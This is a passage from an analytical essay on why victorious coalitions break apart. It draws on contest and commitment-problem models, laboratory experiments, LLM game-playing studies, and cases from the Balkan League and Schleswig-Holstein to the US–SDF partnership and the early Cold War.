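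Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, compared games with an unknown end to games with a known one. Two copies of a model chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, and the game stopped as soon as either attacked. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games per condition. With an unknown end, 65% of games ended in an attack. When the prompt stated that the game would last exactly ten periods, all 80 did. Sixty of these attacks came in the first period and only one in the last, so the known end mostly destroyed cooperation at the start rather than in the final period. Some of the models' written reasoning worked backward from period ten to period one.

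One model, Sonnet, accounts for 20 of the 28 extra attacks. It never attacked when the end was unknown and attacked in every game when the end was known. The other models attacked in 52 of 60 games even without a known end, so their attacks had little room to increase. Pooled together, they still attacked more often when the end was known.

Affonso's models also played a game of known length, ten rounds, but for many of them cooperation did not unravel. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through the ninth, and dropped to zero in the tenth. This resembles the behavior of the calculating player in Kreps's model more than strict backward induction. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, several times the human rate. Affonso suggests that such models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may simply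 not apply backward induction. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

These results conflict less with Chupilkin's than they first appear to. Chupilkin counted a game as a failure if either player attacked once. If two players each independently cooperate in 57% of final rounds, both will cooperate in only about a third of them. Chupilkin's game also ended with the first attack, so players could not repair relations afterwards.

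Smaller models are a poor guide to how the prospect of an end affects cooperation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the end was uncertain, but its cooperation did not drop in the last round of a fixed game. Models smaller than that gave the same response whatever they were told about the end. AI companies have since released more capable models than any in these experiments, and the sharp changes between generations make it unwise to assume that the new ones behave similarly. Chupilkin also warns against applying his results directly to states. The results are mainly useful for showing that changing only what players are told about the end can change whether they cooperate.

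### The United States and the Syrian Democratic Forces

The partnership against the Islamic State (ISIS) shows what can happen when one partner no longer needs the other. ISIS seized large parts of Syria and Iraq and declared a caliphate in 2014. That year the United States began bombing ISIS to support Kurdish fighters in the Syrian town of Kobani. In 2015 those fighters joined with Arab and other groups to form the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF). The SDF controlled nearly a third of Syria before its deal with the government in Damascus, according to *Syrian army begins integrating SDF brigades under deal* in Hürriyet Daily News.

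The United States and the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) shared a narrow goal, defeating ISIS. The United States wanted a local army to do this, while the SDF's leaders also wanted to protect the autonomous region they governed. That region was a problem for the United States because its NATO ally Turkey regarded the SDF's main Kurdish militia as a terrorist group.

ISIS lost its last territory in Syria in March 2019, but the partnership continued because there was still work to do. *America Pivots Away From Syria's Kurds*, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, describes how the SDF went on to guard captured ISIS fighters and lead the effort to prevent a revival. In the model's terms, *b* fell but did not reach zero. The SDF was also warned that American protection had limits when, in October 2019, the United States pulled troops back from part of the Turkish border and Turkey attacked the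 SDF there within days.

The bigger change came after rebels overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024. The United States began withdrawing troops in April 2025, according to *US-led coalition*, published by the European Union's asylum agency. Late that year the new government joined the international coalition against ISIS. It gave Washington another partner that could do the SDF's job, and it was the recognised government of the whole country.

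On 20 January 2026, as the Syrian army was driving the SDF out of much of the northeast, the American envoy Tom Barrack said publicly that the SDF's original purpose as the main ground force against ISIS had "largely expired", because Damascus was willing and able to take over security, including the prisons (AFP, *US envoy says purpose of anti-IS alliance with Kurds 'largely expired'*, 2026). Kurdistan24's *US Signals End of SDF Era, Urges Them to Join Damascus* reports his argument that Washington had chosen the SDF because Syria had no functioning central state to work with and Assad's alliances with Iran and Russia made him unsuitable. By this account, the partnership had always depended on the lack of a better option. But Barrack was justifying a decision his government had already made, so his statement is better evidence of its policy in 2026 than of what American officials had told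 the SDF in earlier years.

The SDF's expectations are harder to establish. AFP reports that it had been pleading for Washington to intervene against the Syrian army, which suggests that its leaders hoped their service against ISIS had earned them some protection, but doesn't show that Washington had promised any. Barrack instead argued that Kurds would gain "far more than the semi-autonomy offered by the SDF" through constitutional, social and cultural rights under the new state, as Yetkin Report (2026) quotes him. Two days later he met the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, and reportedly repeated that the force should integrate fully into the Syrian army (The Washington Times, 2026).

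The SDF was in a weak position because its cooperation with the United States rested on a single issue. It could threaten to stop fighting ISIS or guarding prisoners, but that threat became much weaker once the Syrian government could do both jobs. The Syrian government could also offer the United States a recognised partner and a better relationship with Turkey, while the SDF had nothing else the United States needed. The SDF also could not easily gain by abandoning the United States first, since it had no other protector of comparable strength. This may be why fear of an American exit did not make it leave earlier, as the simple model might suggest it would. The model gives both partners the same payoffs, but here they were very unequal.

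The Syrian government and the SDF agreed on a ceasefire and a phased integration on 30 January. The United States announced on 16 April that it had completed its withdrawal and handed over its last base. By the summer, four SDF brigades had joined the army and the government had taken over prisons, oil wells and border crossings, according to an official overseeing the process (Shafaq News, *Syria-SDF integration enters 'final phase'*). Abdi announced the SDF's dissolution on 25 August (Abdalla, 2026, *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF is dissolved as fighters join state forces*). In early September, a Syrian official described the integration as nearing completion (Arab News, 2026, *Syrian official to Asharq Al-Awsat*).

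The partnership between Washington and the SDF lapsed without the two fighting each other, but the SDF lost most of its territory to the partner that replaced it. Its former leaders have kept some influence. Sipan Hamo, an SDF commander who became a deputy defence minister, wants the new constitution to guarantee Kurdish rights. He also said the state would recognise those killed or wounded fighting ISIS, according to Kurdistan24's Persian-language report on the integration. But the constitution still did not include those rights in late August, when *SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved* (Aldroubi, 2026) described relations with Damascus as tense.

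## Fights over the division of the gains

The United States did not claim any of the land that the SDF took from ISIS, so the two never had to divide it. Partners who want the same gains have another reason to fall out after victory, because each would like a larger share and there is nothing left to take from the enemy.

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker assumed a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is another's loss. Suppose three states hold ten provinces each, and two of them conquer the third and split its land equally. They now have 15 each, and a winner that wants a sixteenth must take it from its partner. Riker concluded that a coalition of everyone still in the contest gains its members nothing, because there are no losers to take from. He therefore expected the victors in a total war to split into new sides, and he read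 the aftermath of the Napoleonic Wars and of both world wars this way. For the same reason, he expected coalitions to be only as large as they need to be to win, since each extra member claims a share of the gains and leaves one fewer loser to take them from.

The argument assumes that the total gains are fixed. If the two winners trade with each other, a state may lose more in trade by seizing three provinces than the provinces are worth. Partners may also want different things. In 1866, for example, Italy wanted Venetia, while Prussia wanted control of northern Germany.

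War over a fixed amount of land is not zero-sum, because neither side gets back the lives and money it spends. Some peaceful division would leave both better off than fighting, if they could agree on one and trust each other to keep it. Riker's argument explains why the winners' interests conflict, but not why they would fight rather than bargain. Shifts in power between them are one possible reason.

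### What an internal fight costs

Economists often describe a fight over a prize as a kind of lottery. Two former allies, A and B, compete for a prize worth *V*. Each decides how much to spend, and neither gets its spending back. A's chance of winning equals A's share of the total spending, so if A spends 30 and B spends 10, A wins three times in four. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A can expect to end up with

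*Va*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*.

A should keep spending until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. An extra unit raises A's chance of winning by *b*/(*a* + *b*)², so A stops where

*Vb*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1.

The same reasoning for B gives *Va*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1, and both equations can hold only if *a* = *b*. The condition then becomes *V*/(4*a*) = 1, so each spends *V*/4. With a prize of 100, each spends 25 on an even chance of winning, for an expected net gain of 50 − 25 = 25. Together they gain only 50, because they spend the other 50 fighting over the prize.

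That half is specific to this lottery. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) sets out a more general version, in which each side's spending is raised to a power *r* before the two are compared. Each side then spends *rV*/4, provided *r* is no greater than 2. At *r* = 0.5 the pair keeps 75 of the 100, and at *r* = 2 it keeps nothing. Former allies lose the most to infighting where a small advantage in strength is likely to decide the outcome.

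### Why it is puzzling that alliances form

*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) adds a common enemy, C, to the model. A and B must first beat C in the same kind of lottery, in which their spending is added together. If they win, they either split the prize equally or fight over it.

Let *s* be the allies' combined spending, *c* the enemy's, and *v* what victory is worth to each ally. Each ally spends until *vc*/(*s* + *c*)² = 1, and the enemy spends until *Vs*/(*s* + *c*)² = 1. Dividing one condition by the other gives *c*/*s* = *V*/*v*. Allies who will share equally have *v* = *V*/2, so the enemy spends twice as much as both of them together. If they expect to fight each other over the prize, *v* is *V*/4 and the enemy spends four times as much. The table gives the results for a prize of 100, with a three-way contest between separate players for comparison.

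| | Allies share equally | Allies fight afterwards | No alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B's combined spending | 11.1 | 4 | 44.4 |
| C's spending | 22.2 | 16 | 22.2 |
| Chance that C wins | 67% | 80% | 33% |
| A and B's combined payoff | 22.2 | 6 | 22.2 |
| C's payoff | 44.4 | 64 | 11.1 |

Expecting to fight each other over the gains cuts the allies' effort by nearly two-thirds, from 11.1 to 4. Even allies who are sure to share peacefully gain nothing by joining forces. Each supplies all of its own effort but receives only half of what that effort wins, so each would rather leave the effort to the other. The enemy benefits from the alliance whether the allies expect to fight or to share.

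*Fight Alone or Together* (Ke, 2013) calls this the "paradox of alliance formation", since real alliances are common. One way to resolve it is to drop the assumption that any player can spend as much as it likes. An alliance can benefit its members if they have limited budgets or if each has something the other lacks. Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece each had good reason to think they could not beat the Ottoman Empire alone.

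The result also depends on there being a single prize. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (Shah, 2026) finds that when players spread their resources over many separate contests, some alliance raises the partners' combined payoff in almost every case. For example, one partner may leave certain contests to the other.

An alliance may also help its members by discouraging their opponent, a psychological effect that the model leaves out. Ke had 216 students play either a three-way contest or a contest of two against one. The rules gave everyone the same financial incentives in both, but lone players facing a pair spent much less than players in the three-way contest.

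### Former allies against strangers

Ke, Konrad and Morath tested the model with students in Munich. The detailed figures here come from their 2010 draft, whose conclusions differ from those they later published. The draft covers 240 students, who played 12 rounds for a prize of 450 tokens, worth €10. They kept the same role throughout but met new partners in each round, so nobody could build a lasting relationship. The table shows total spending in the last six rounds as a percentage of the prize.

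| Treatment | Students | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two allies against one, equal split | 72 | 33% | 63% |
| The same, with the prize doubled | 72 | 33% | 64% |
| Two allies against one, then a fight: first stage | 72 | 20% | 66% |
| The same students: fight between the winners | – | 50% | 76% |
| Two strangers | 24 | 50% | 80% |

Everyone spent far more than the model predicts, which is normal for such experiments. Across 30 studies of contests between individuals, Sheremeta reports a median overspend of 72%. Some people seem to enjoy winning for its own sake, or care about doing better than others.

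In the draft, expecting a fight over the prize made little difference to how much the allies spent against the lone player. Each spent about 16.4% of the prize when they were going to share it and about 1.5 percentage points less when they were going to fight over it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Having been allies also made little difference to how much they spent fighting each other. Strangers spent an average of 180 tokens on this in the later rounds, and former allies spent about 8 fewer, again not a significant difference. Former allies were more likely than strangers to say afterwards that they had tried to keep spending low for both players' sake (37.5% against 16.7%), but their spending didn't clearly reflect this.

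The abstracts of the two versions contradict each other. *Brothers in Arms* (2010), the working paper, concludes that expected infighting "does not discourage alliance members" from making a large effort against the enemy. In the published article, Ke and colleagues conclude that expected infighting does reduce the allies' joint effort, and that former allies fight each other harder than strangers do. Konrad, Ke and Morath (2012) had already reached the new conclusions when they presented the paper at a German economics conference.

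Some of this could be due to chance. The draft's estimate of how expected infighting affected effort was so imprecise that it was also consistent with a fall of about a third. The comparison with strangers was even weaker because it used a single session of 24 strangers in six independent groups. The true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 44 tokens less to 28 tokens more.

But the draft and the final results also differ on how much the allies spent, and chance is a poor explanation for that difference. In the draft, two allies who would share the prize spent slightly more between them than the lone player. In the final results, according to the Max Planck Society's press release *Once the conflict is over* (2012), they spent only half as much as the lone player, as the model predicts. A new statistical test on the same data could hardly produce a change that large. The researchers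 most likely ran new sessions or changed the set-up, though neither abstract mentions this. The published conclusion is the better guide, and the team's next experiment supports it, but the draft shows that the effect may not appear under every set-up.

### Equal shares, unequal shares and promises

In the working paper *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013) let the winners choose whether to share or fight, which the rules had decided in the Munich experiment. The 282 students played 24 rounds for the same prize of 450 tokens. After a victory, each ally voted to split the prize or to fight for all of it. If both voted to fight, they fought, and if only one did, there was a 90% chance of a fight.

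In the basic treatment, a peaceful split gave each ally half. In another, it gave one ally 70% and the other 30%, and they learned who would get which only after winning. The last two treatments kept the equal split but asked the allies beforehand whether they meant to share or fight, though they could change their minds later without penalty. These declarations were private in one treatment and visible to everyone in the other.

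| Treatment | Individual votes to fight | Victories that ended in a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 13.6% | 24.0% |
| 70/30 split | 32.6% | 54.5% |
| Equal split, private declarations | 16.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal split, public declarations | 14.4% | 25.4% |

Unequal shares more than doubled the rate of infighting. The increase came from the players offered 30%, who were about 31 percentage points more likely to vote for a fight than those offered 70%. Their share was worth 135 tokens, while a fight was worth 112.5 in the model. Actual fights left players with only about 60 on average, because they spent 165 tokens for an even chance of 450. Ke and colleagues suggest that people care about how they do compared with their partner, so some prefer an even fight to a larger sum that leaves them with less than their partner.

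The prospect of unequal shares also weakened the alliance before it had won anything. Allies in the 70/30 treatment each spent about 17 tokens less against the common enemy than the roughly 54 spent in the basic treatment. Since a player's average share was the same in both treatments, the most likely reason is that allies expected more infighting.

Players who had spent more than their partner against the enemy were also more likely to vote for a fight, by about one percentage point for every 10 extra tokens. Larger gaps in spending made the fights more intense. The player who had spent more may have felt entitled to a larger share, or may have wanted to punish the other for shirking.

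Promises made no clear difference to the rate of infighting. In the public treatment, 88.9% of declarations were peaceful, compared with 80.9% in the private one, which suggests that some players said what their partner wanted to hear. About 69% of the public declarations that players went back on were promises to share. Players took open threats seriously, spending about 31 tokens less against the common enemy when their partner had announced a fight. The published article by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) reports the same main findings on unequal shares, promises and contributions.

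### What anonymous games leave out

The students could not talk to one another, choose their allies or knowingly meet the same partner again. Ke and colleagues deliberately excluded these options because in real alliances they are hard to separate from the causes of a quarrel. But these options may also keep many alliances peaceful. Sheremeta's review finds that people contribute more to their group when they can communicate or punish members who hold back, although most of that evidence concerns the struggle against the other side rather than the division afterwards. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013) find that players who chose to form an alliance coped better with the temptation to leave the work to a partner than players forced into one.

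The declarations in the experiment were also weaker than most treaties. A government that breaks a public promise may lose the trust of other states or its own voters, but the students were anonymous and soon changed partners. The experiment is good evidence that words alone have little effect, but it didn't test promises that have serious consequences for whoever breaks them.

The prize in the experiments also differed from the spoils of war. Money is easy to divide and worth the same to both players, but a port or a province may be hard to divide and worth more to one ally than to another. No outsider could take any of the prize money, and the beaten opponent could not return to reclaim some of it. The 24% and 54.5% of laboratory victories that ended in a fight are therefore not comparable with the 12 in 26 winning coalitions whose members later went to war. The experiments are more useful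 for showing which conditions make infighting more likely, and several of those conditions were present in the Balkans in 1913.

### The Balkan League

The members of the Balkan League agreed to fight the Ottoman Empire before they had fully agreed on how to divide its land. Bulgaria and Serbia signed their alliance in March 1912. A secret annex promised Bulgaria the land east of the Rhodope mountains and the river Struma, and Serbia the land north and west of the Shar mountains, but most of Macedonia lay between these two areas.

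Under the annex, that middle region could become autonomous. If this proved impossible, a line from the Bulgarian border south-west to Lake Ohrid would divide it. Serbia promised to claim nothing beyond the line, which left towns such as Bitola and Prilep to Bulgaria. The area on the other side, which included Skopje, became known as the contested zone, and the two governments agreed that the Russian tsar would decide who got it. Bulgaria's treaty with Greece, signed that May, did not divide any territory, although both countries wanted the port of Salonika, now Thessaloniki.

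The territory that the armies occupied during the war did not match these terms. Bulgaria sent most of its troops to Thrace, where they faced the main Ottoman force. Serbia occupied much of Macedonia, including Bitola, and the Greek army reached Salonika shortly before the Bulgarians did. By the end of 1912, Serbia and Greece held much of the land that Bulgaria expected to receive.

Serbia then lost some of the land it had expected to gain. Its troops had reached the Adriatic coast in November, but Austria-Hungary and Italy opposed a Serbian port there. The great powers backed the creation of an Albanian state, and Serbia had to withdraw. It asked Bulgaria to revise the treaty to let it keep the Macedonian land it held. Serbian ministers argued that Bulgaria had not sent the troops it had promised to the Macedonian front, while Serbia had sent men and guns to help Bulgaria take Adrianople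 (now Edirne). Bulgaria insisted on the treaty as written and pointed to its own heavier losses.

So both governments could claim to have done more than their share and to be getting too little for it. In the experiment, unequal shares and unequal contributions each made a fight more likely. Riker's reasoning also fits, because the Ottomans had lost almost all their European territory, so any compensation for Serbia in Macedonia had to come out of Bulgaria's share.

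Serbia and Greece allied against Bulgaria on 1 June 1913, two days after the peace treaty with the Ottomans. Russia offered to arbitrate, but Serbia and Bulgaria disagreed about how much of Macedonia the arbitration should cover. On the night of 29 June, Bulgarian troops attacked their former allies. Romania then invaded Bulgaria from the north, and the Ottomans recaptured Adrianople. Under the peace treaty signed at Bucharest in August, Bulgaria kept only about a tenth of Macedonia and gave up land to Romania.

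Bulgaria did much worse than would be expected from the contest model, in which two equal players waste half the prize between them. In 1913 two of Bulgaria's former allies combined against it, and outsiders, including the enemy the three had just beaten, took some of the gains. A state that considers fighting its partners over the spoils has to allow for others joining in.

Albania's creation was probably only one reason the partition failed. Nikola Pašić, Serbia's prime minister, had already circulated claims to towns on Bulgaria's side of the line before the war began. Bulgaria and Greece would also have disputed Salonika regardless of what happened on the Adriatic. But losing the coast gave Serbia a much stronger reason to break an agreement it already disliked. The annex fixed a line but made no provision for a partner losing its gains elsewhere, and by then Serbia's army held the land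 it was supposed to hand over.

### Austria and Prussia after 1864

Schleswig and Holstein were difficult for Austria and Prussia to share because they were worth much more to Prussia, which was close by and wanted to annex them, than to Austria, which was far away and had little use for them. In August 1864 their ministers met at Schönbrunn, near Vienna, and discussed an exchange that might have satisfied both, but nothing came of it. Prussia would have taken the duchies and helped Austria recover Lombardy, which Austria had lost in 1859.

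The division of August 1865 instead put Prussia in charge of Schleswig and Austria in charge of Holstein. Austria then allowed supporters of a rival claimant, the Duke of Augustenburg, to campaign in Holstein, and Prussia protested. In June 1866 Austria referred the duchies' future to the assembly of the German Confederation, a league that included both powers. Prussia called this a breach of their agreement, sent troops into Holstein, and was at war with Austria within days.

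Historians disagree about whether the duchies caused the war or, as Davis argues, only gave two long-standing rivals an occasion to fight. Nearly every step in the final quarrel concerned the duchies, but the peace terms support Davis's view. Besides the duchies, Prussia annexed Hanover and several other German states, and it made Austria accept the end of the Confederation.

Peace terms are imperfect evidence of why a war began, because victors often ask for more than they originally wanted. Prussia's conduct before the war is better evidence. In April 1866, a day after allying with Italy, Prussia proposed an elected parliament for Germany. This directly challenged Austria's position and had little to do with the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. A better division of the duchies might have delayed the war, but it would not have removed that challenge.

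## Shifts in power between partners and the threats that remain

Former partners may go to war even when both know that dividing the gains peacefully would leave them better off. This can happen when one partner is about to become much stronger, because it will later be able to break the agreement and gain by doing so. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### A promise that the stronger side will not keep

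Suppose A and B have won a prize that yields 1 a period for eleven periods. If they fight over it, the winner keeps everything from then on, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A would win a war with probability 0.6 in the first period, but only 0.3 from the second period on, because B is growing faster.

A can expect 0.6 × 11 − 0.1 = 6.5 from fighting now, and B can expect 0.4 × 11 − 0.1 = 4.3. Both would do better with a peaceful split of 6.6 for A and 4.4 for B, but B would have to keep giving A 0.6 a period after B had become the stronger side. B could then get 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 = 6.9 by fighting, so it would not settle for less, and A would get at most 3.1 of the remaining 10. Even if B gives up the whole of the first period's yield, A can get only 1 + 3.1 = 4.1 from a peace that B will honour, which is less than the 6.5 it expects from fighting now. A therefore attacks, even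 though neither side has misjudged the other and B would have been better off if it could have committed to the peaceful split.

The political scientist James Fearon described this problem in 1995, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general condition for it. War follows if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides together save by staying at peace. In the example, B's amount grows by 2.6, from 4.3 to 6.9, while peace saves only 0.2.

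The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.3 in ten steps of three percentage points. After the first step, B could promise A 1 + 0.57 × 10 + 0.1 = 6.8, more than the 6.5 A would get by fighting. The same holds at every later step, so the partners stay at peace even though A's chance of winning still falls to 0.3. With these numbers, A would tolerate a fall of up to six points before the second period.

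The spoils can cause a sudden shift in power. Fearon found that two states bargaining over land that strengthens its holder need not fight if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. A mountain pass or a fortress may change it a lot at once. Powell calculates that if both sides are patient and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, such a jump has to change the chance of winning by at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause war. That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the prize, and about 43 points if it destroys three-tenths.

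Powell also treats disputes over things that cannot be divided as commitment problems. Bulgaria and Greece could not both have Salonika, but they could have drawn lots for it, with odds that matched their chances of winning a war, and avoided the losses of fighting. However, the loser would still have had an army and no reason to accept the result. Waiting would also have weakened Bulgaria, whose commanders warned in June 1913 that they could not keep their troops under arms much longer.

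Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this account explains why a war starts but not how fighting removes the cause. In the example, war settles everything because the winner takes the prize for good. Real wars often end in a settlement between two surviving states, whose relative power can keep shifting. The objection is fair, and the model explains why partners attack better than it explains when they stop.

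### How a surviving enemy can keep the winners together

Peace between the winners is easier to keep when each would lose more by fighting. A defeated enemy adds to what they would lose to each other if it is still strong enough to exploit the fight. With war losses of *c* for each side, A gets 6.6 − *c* by fighting now, while the best peace that B will honour gives A 4 + *c*.

| Cost of war to each side | A's payoff from fighting now | Best peace that B will honour |
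|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.7 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2.0 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

Peace holds once the cost reaches 1.3. A higher cost makes an attack less attractive to A today. It also makes B less willing to fight later, so B has to leave A a larger share.

This depends on the enemy remaining dangerous. If it could exploit a war now but would be harmless by the second period, B would be free to take 6.9 later, and A could again expect only 4.1 from peace. The loss from fighting now would then have to be 2.5 to stop A from attacking, nearly twice as much as when the threat lasts. A residual threat that both partners expect to fade therefore does much less to keep them from fighting each other than one they expect to last.

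Scott Wolford's article *The Problem of Shared Victory* (2017) applies the commitment problem to coalitions that win wars. The winners need a settlement among themselves as well as with the loser, and a shift in power between them can undermine it even if the loser doesn't challenge it. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, by Phillips and Wolford, also considers the loser's strength. In their model, a shift in power can lead the winners to fight each other, but a powerful loser that wants to overturn the settlement may keep them at peace where war would otherwise be inevitable. The rising partner needs the other's help to hold off the old enemy, so its promise to leave the other a fair share becomes believable.

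The record since 1815 fits the model's prediction. In 12 of 26 winning coalitions, members later fought a war against each other. Such wars were more likely when power shifted within the coalition, but only if the defeated side was not too powerful. This result is better evidence for the model than a simple link between power shifts and war would be, since many theories predict that link.

The evidence is still limited. Dividing 26 coalitions by whether power shifted and whether the loser stayed strong gives four groups of six or seven. If neither factor mattered, about three coalitions in each group would have broken up, so reclassifying one or two wars could change the pattern. Counting pairs of members instead would add less evidence than the larger number of cases suggests, because wars cluster within coalitions.

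The winners also partly decide how strong the loser remains. Victors who trust each other may feel able to crush an enemy, while victors who are already quarrelling may want to preserve it as a future ally. After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union each rebuilt the part of Germany it controlled, largely because of their quarrel. If the loser's strength is correlated with relations among the winners, either could therefore be causing the other.

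A surviving enemy can divide the winners by siding with some of them. Dissatisfied powers may try to draw members away from a coalition whose unity is in doubt, according to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. In January 1815, Britain and Austria were disputing the future of Poland and Saxony with their partners Russia and Prussia, and they signed a secret alliance against those partners with France, their recently defeated enemy. The powers settled the dispute in February, and after Napoleon returned to France in March, the four renewed their alliance against him. France's population and resources had not changed since January, but Napoleon's return made it a threat to all four powers, including the two that had found it a useful partner under the restored king.

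A remaining threat may stop the winners from fighting each other without making them share the burden of containing it. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos 2026) models a great power and its partners defending an existing order against a challenger. In the model, anything that makes the great power more willing to fight improves deterrence, but it also encourages the partners to leave the work to the great power.

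### Partners who fear being next

Members of a coalition may also hold back from expelling a partner because of what the remaining members would do next. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) modelled a group of rulers in which any members who together outweigh the rest can expel the rest for good. Those who remain share power in proportion to their strength, and nobody can make a binding promise not to turn on the others later.

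Suppose four members have strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 6. The three weaker members have a combined strength of 12, so they can expel the strongest. None of the remaining three is stronger than the other two combined, so any further expulsion needs two of them to act together. But a pair is never stable, because its stronger member can expel the weaker.

| Who joins forces | Whom they expel | What follows | Who therefore refuses |
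|---|---|---|---|
| The 3 and the 4 | The 5 | The 4 expels the 3 | The 3 |
| The 3 and the 5 | The 4 | The 5 expels the 3 | The 3 |
| The 4 and the 5 | The 3 | The 5 expels the 4 | The 4 |

The 3, 4 and 5 stay together because whichever of them helped a stronger partner expel the third would be expelled next. Fear of being next could not save the 6, because once it was gone, none of the remaining three had reason to be afraid. Members of such a coalition need not like or trust each other. More trust could even be harmful, because if the 3 wrongly believed that the 4 would spare it, the two would expel the 5.

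Suppose three partners have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. If the 5 grows to 8, it outweighs the other two combined and can expel both. The 4 would like to expel the 5 before that happens, but it needs help from the 3, which the 4 could expel next. The 3's fear of being expelled, which protected the 5 when the partners were more equal, can therefore also protect it while it becomes too strong to stop.

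This changes if the expelled partner, with a strength of 6, could return and take over whenever the remaining rulers were weaker than it. A partner with a strength of 4 or 5 could not hold it off alone, so each would have another reason to keep its partners. The partner with a strength of 8 could, and would need the others only if the outsider had grown stronger than 8. The residual threat therefore holds the coalition together only while the strongest partner cannot handle the enemy alone.

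Acemoglu and his co-authors assume that the stronger side always wins. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) instead uses a lottery like the one in the contest model, but with each side's strength fixed. If a side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its strength, the 4 and the 5 together beat the 3 with probability 81/90, or 90%. The 4 would then beat the 5 with probability 16/41, or 39%. This gives the 4 about a 35% chance of ending up with everything, slightly more than the third of the benefits it receives in peace. So the 4 joins the attack, although it knows that the 5 will turn on it and probably win.

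They find that most three-way balances are unstable for this reason. A balance lasts only if all three members differ substantially in strength and the contest between them is neither too random nor too predictable. Their main illustration is the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924. Stalin joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and finally turned on his remaining partners.

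Juntas suit these models better than states do. A state that loses a war usually survives, can find allies, and can pay a rival to leave it alone. Both models exclude such payments. The models also assume that everyone knows how strong everyone else is, but few observers in 1924 would have picked Stalin as the most powerful member of the leadership. The lesson that carries over is that fear of being the next target restrains partners less when even a junior partner has a fair chance of winning the next fight.

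### The Allies from 1941 to 1947

Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States promised in January 1942 not to make a separate peace with Germany, and all three kept that promise until Germany surrendered. Breaking it would have been dangerous because Germany, freed from one front, could have turned its whole army on the other. The United States also sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion in supplies.

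Their bargains about the postwar world turned out differently. In Moscow in October 1944, Winston Churchill proposed to Stalin that the Soviet Union have 90% of the influence in Romania and Britain 90% in Greece, with equal shares in Yugoslavia and Hungary. At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin promised free elections in Poland. He also promised to enter the war against Japan within two or three months of Germany's defeat, in return for territory and rights in the Far East.

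Stalin kept the promises that required little of him or brought him gains. He gave the Greek communists no help when British troops fought them in Athens in December 1944, and he declared war on Japan exactly three months after the German surrender. In Poland, where his army was already in control, the communists used the police and a fraudulent count to win the election of January 1947. This is consistent with the worked example, in which a partner honours a bargain that gives it at least as much as it could take for itself. The promise on Greece roughly matched what each side could hold, but keeping the promise on Poland would have left Stalin with less than he already controlled.

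By May 1945 the Soviet Union had about 11 million people under arms and occupied most of eastern Europe and a large part of Germany. It had also lost about 27 million people, and the American economy was roughly four times the size of its own. The United States had nearly finished an atomic bomb, which it first tested that July.

Both sides could expect the balance of power to change. Franklin Roosevelt told Stalin at Yalta that American troops would probably not stay in Europe for more than two years, and the American armed forces shrank from about 12 million in 1945 to about 1.6 million by mid-1947. This reduction favoured the Soviet Union on land. The United States would also lose its monopoly on atomic weapons once Soviet scientists built a bomb, which they did in August 1949.

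The simplest version of the commitment problem predicts that the United States would attack before it lost its nuclear monopoly. Some Americans argued for this, but the government never came close. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Red Army could have responded by overrunning much of western Europe. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to catch up. In the model, the prospect of a destructive war and an apparently slow shift in power both favour peace, but moral objections and public exhaustion, which the model omits, may have mattered just as much.

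The American atomic monopoly created a commitment problem in the negotiations over international control. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. Each side would have had to make itself vulnerable while relying on a promise the other could break, and the talks failed.

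Relations between the Soviet Union and its Western allies broke down over the two years after victory in the Second World War. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past the agreed withdrawal date in March 1946 and left under pressure in May. Also in May, the United States stopped reparations deliveries from its zone of Germany to the Soviet Union. In February 1947 Britain told Washington that it could no longer afford to support Greece and Turkey, and in March President Harry Truman promised to help countries resisting communist pressure. In July the Soviet Union walked out of talks on the Marshall Plan, the American programme of economic aid to Europe.

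The Allies had disarmed Germany and occupied all of it, so it was too weak a threat to hold their coalition together. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, tried to keep Germany a common concern by offering the Soviet Union a 25-year treaty to prevent German rearmament, but the Soviet government refused. It still feared a German revival, as did Britain and France, which signed a treaty against one in March 1947. But a revival was years away, while the Soviet and Western armies already faced each other. The case fits the pattern that Phillips and Wolford found, except that the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other.

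### Why Britain stayed with the stronger partner

In 1945 Britain sided with the United States against the Soviet Union, which it would not have done if states simply sided with the weaker against the stronger. In Walt's terms, the Soviet Union was the greater threat despite its smaller economy, because its army stood in the middle of Germany and the United States was an ocean away.

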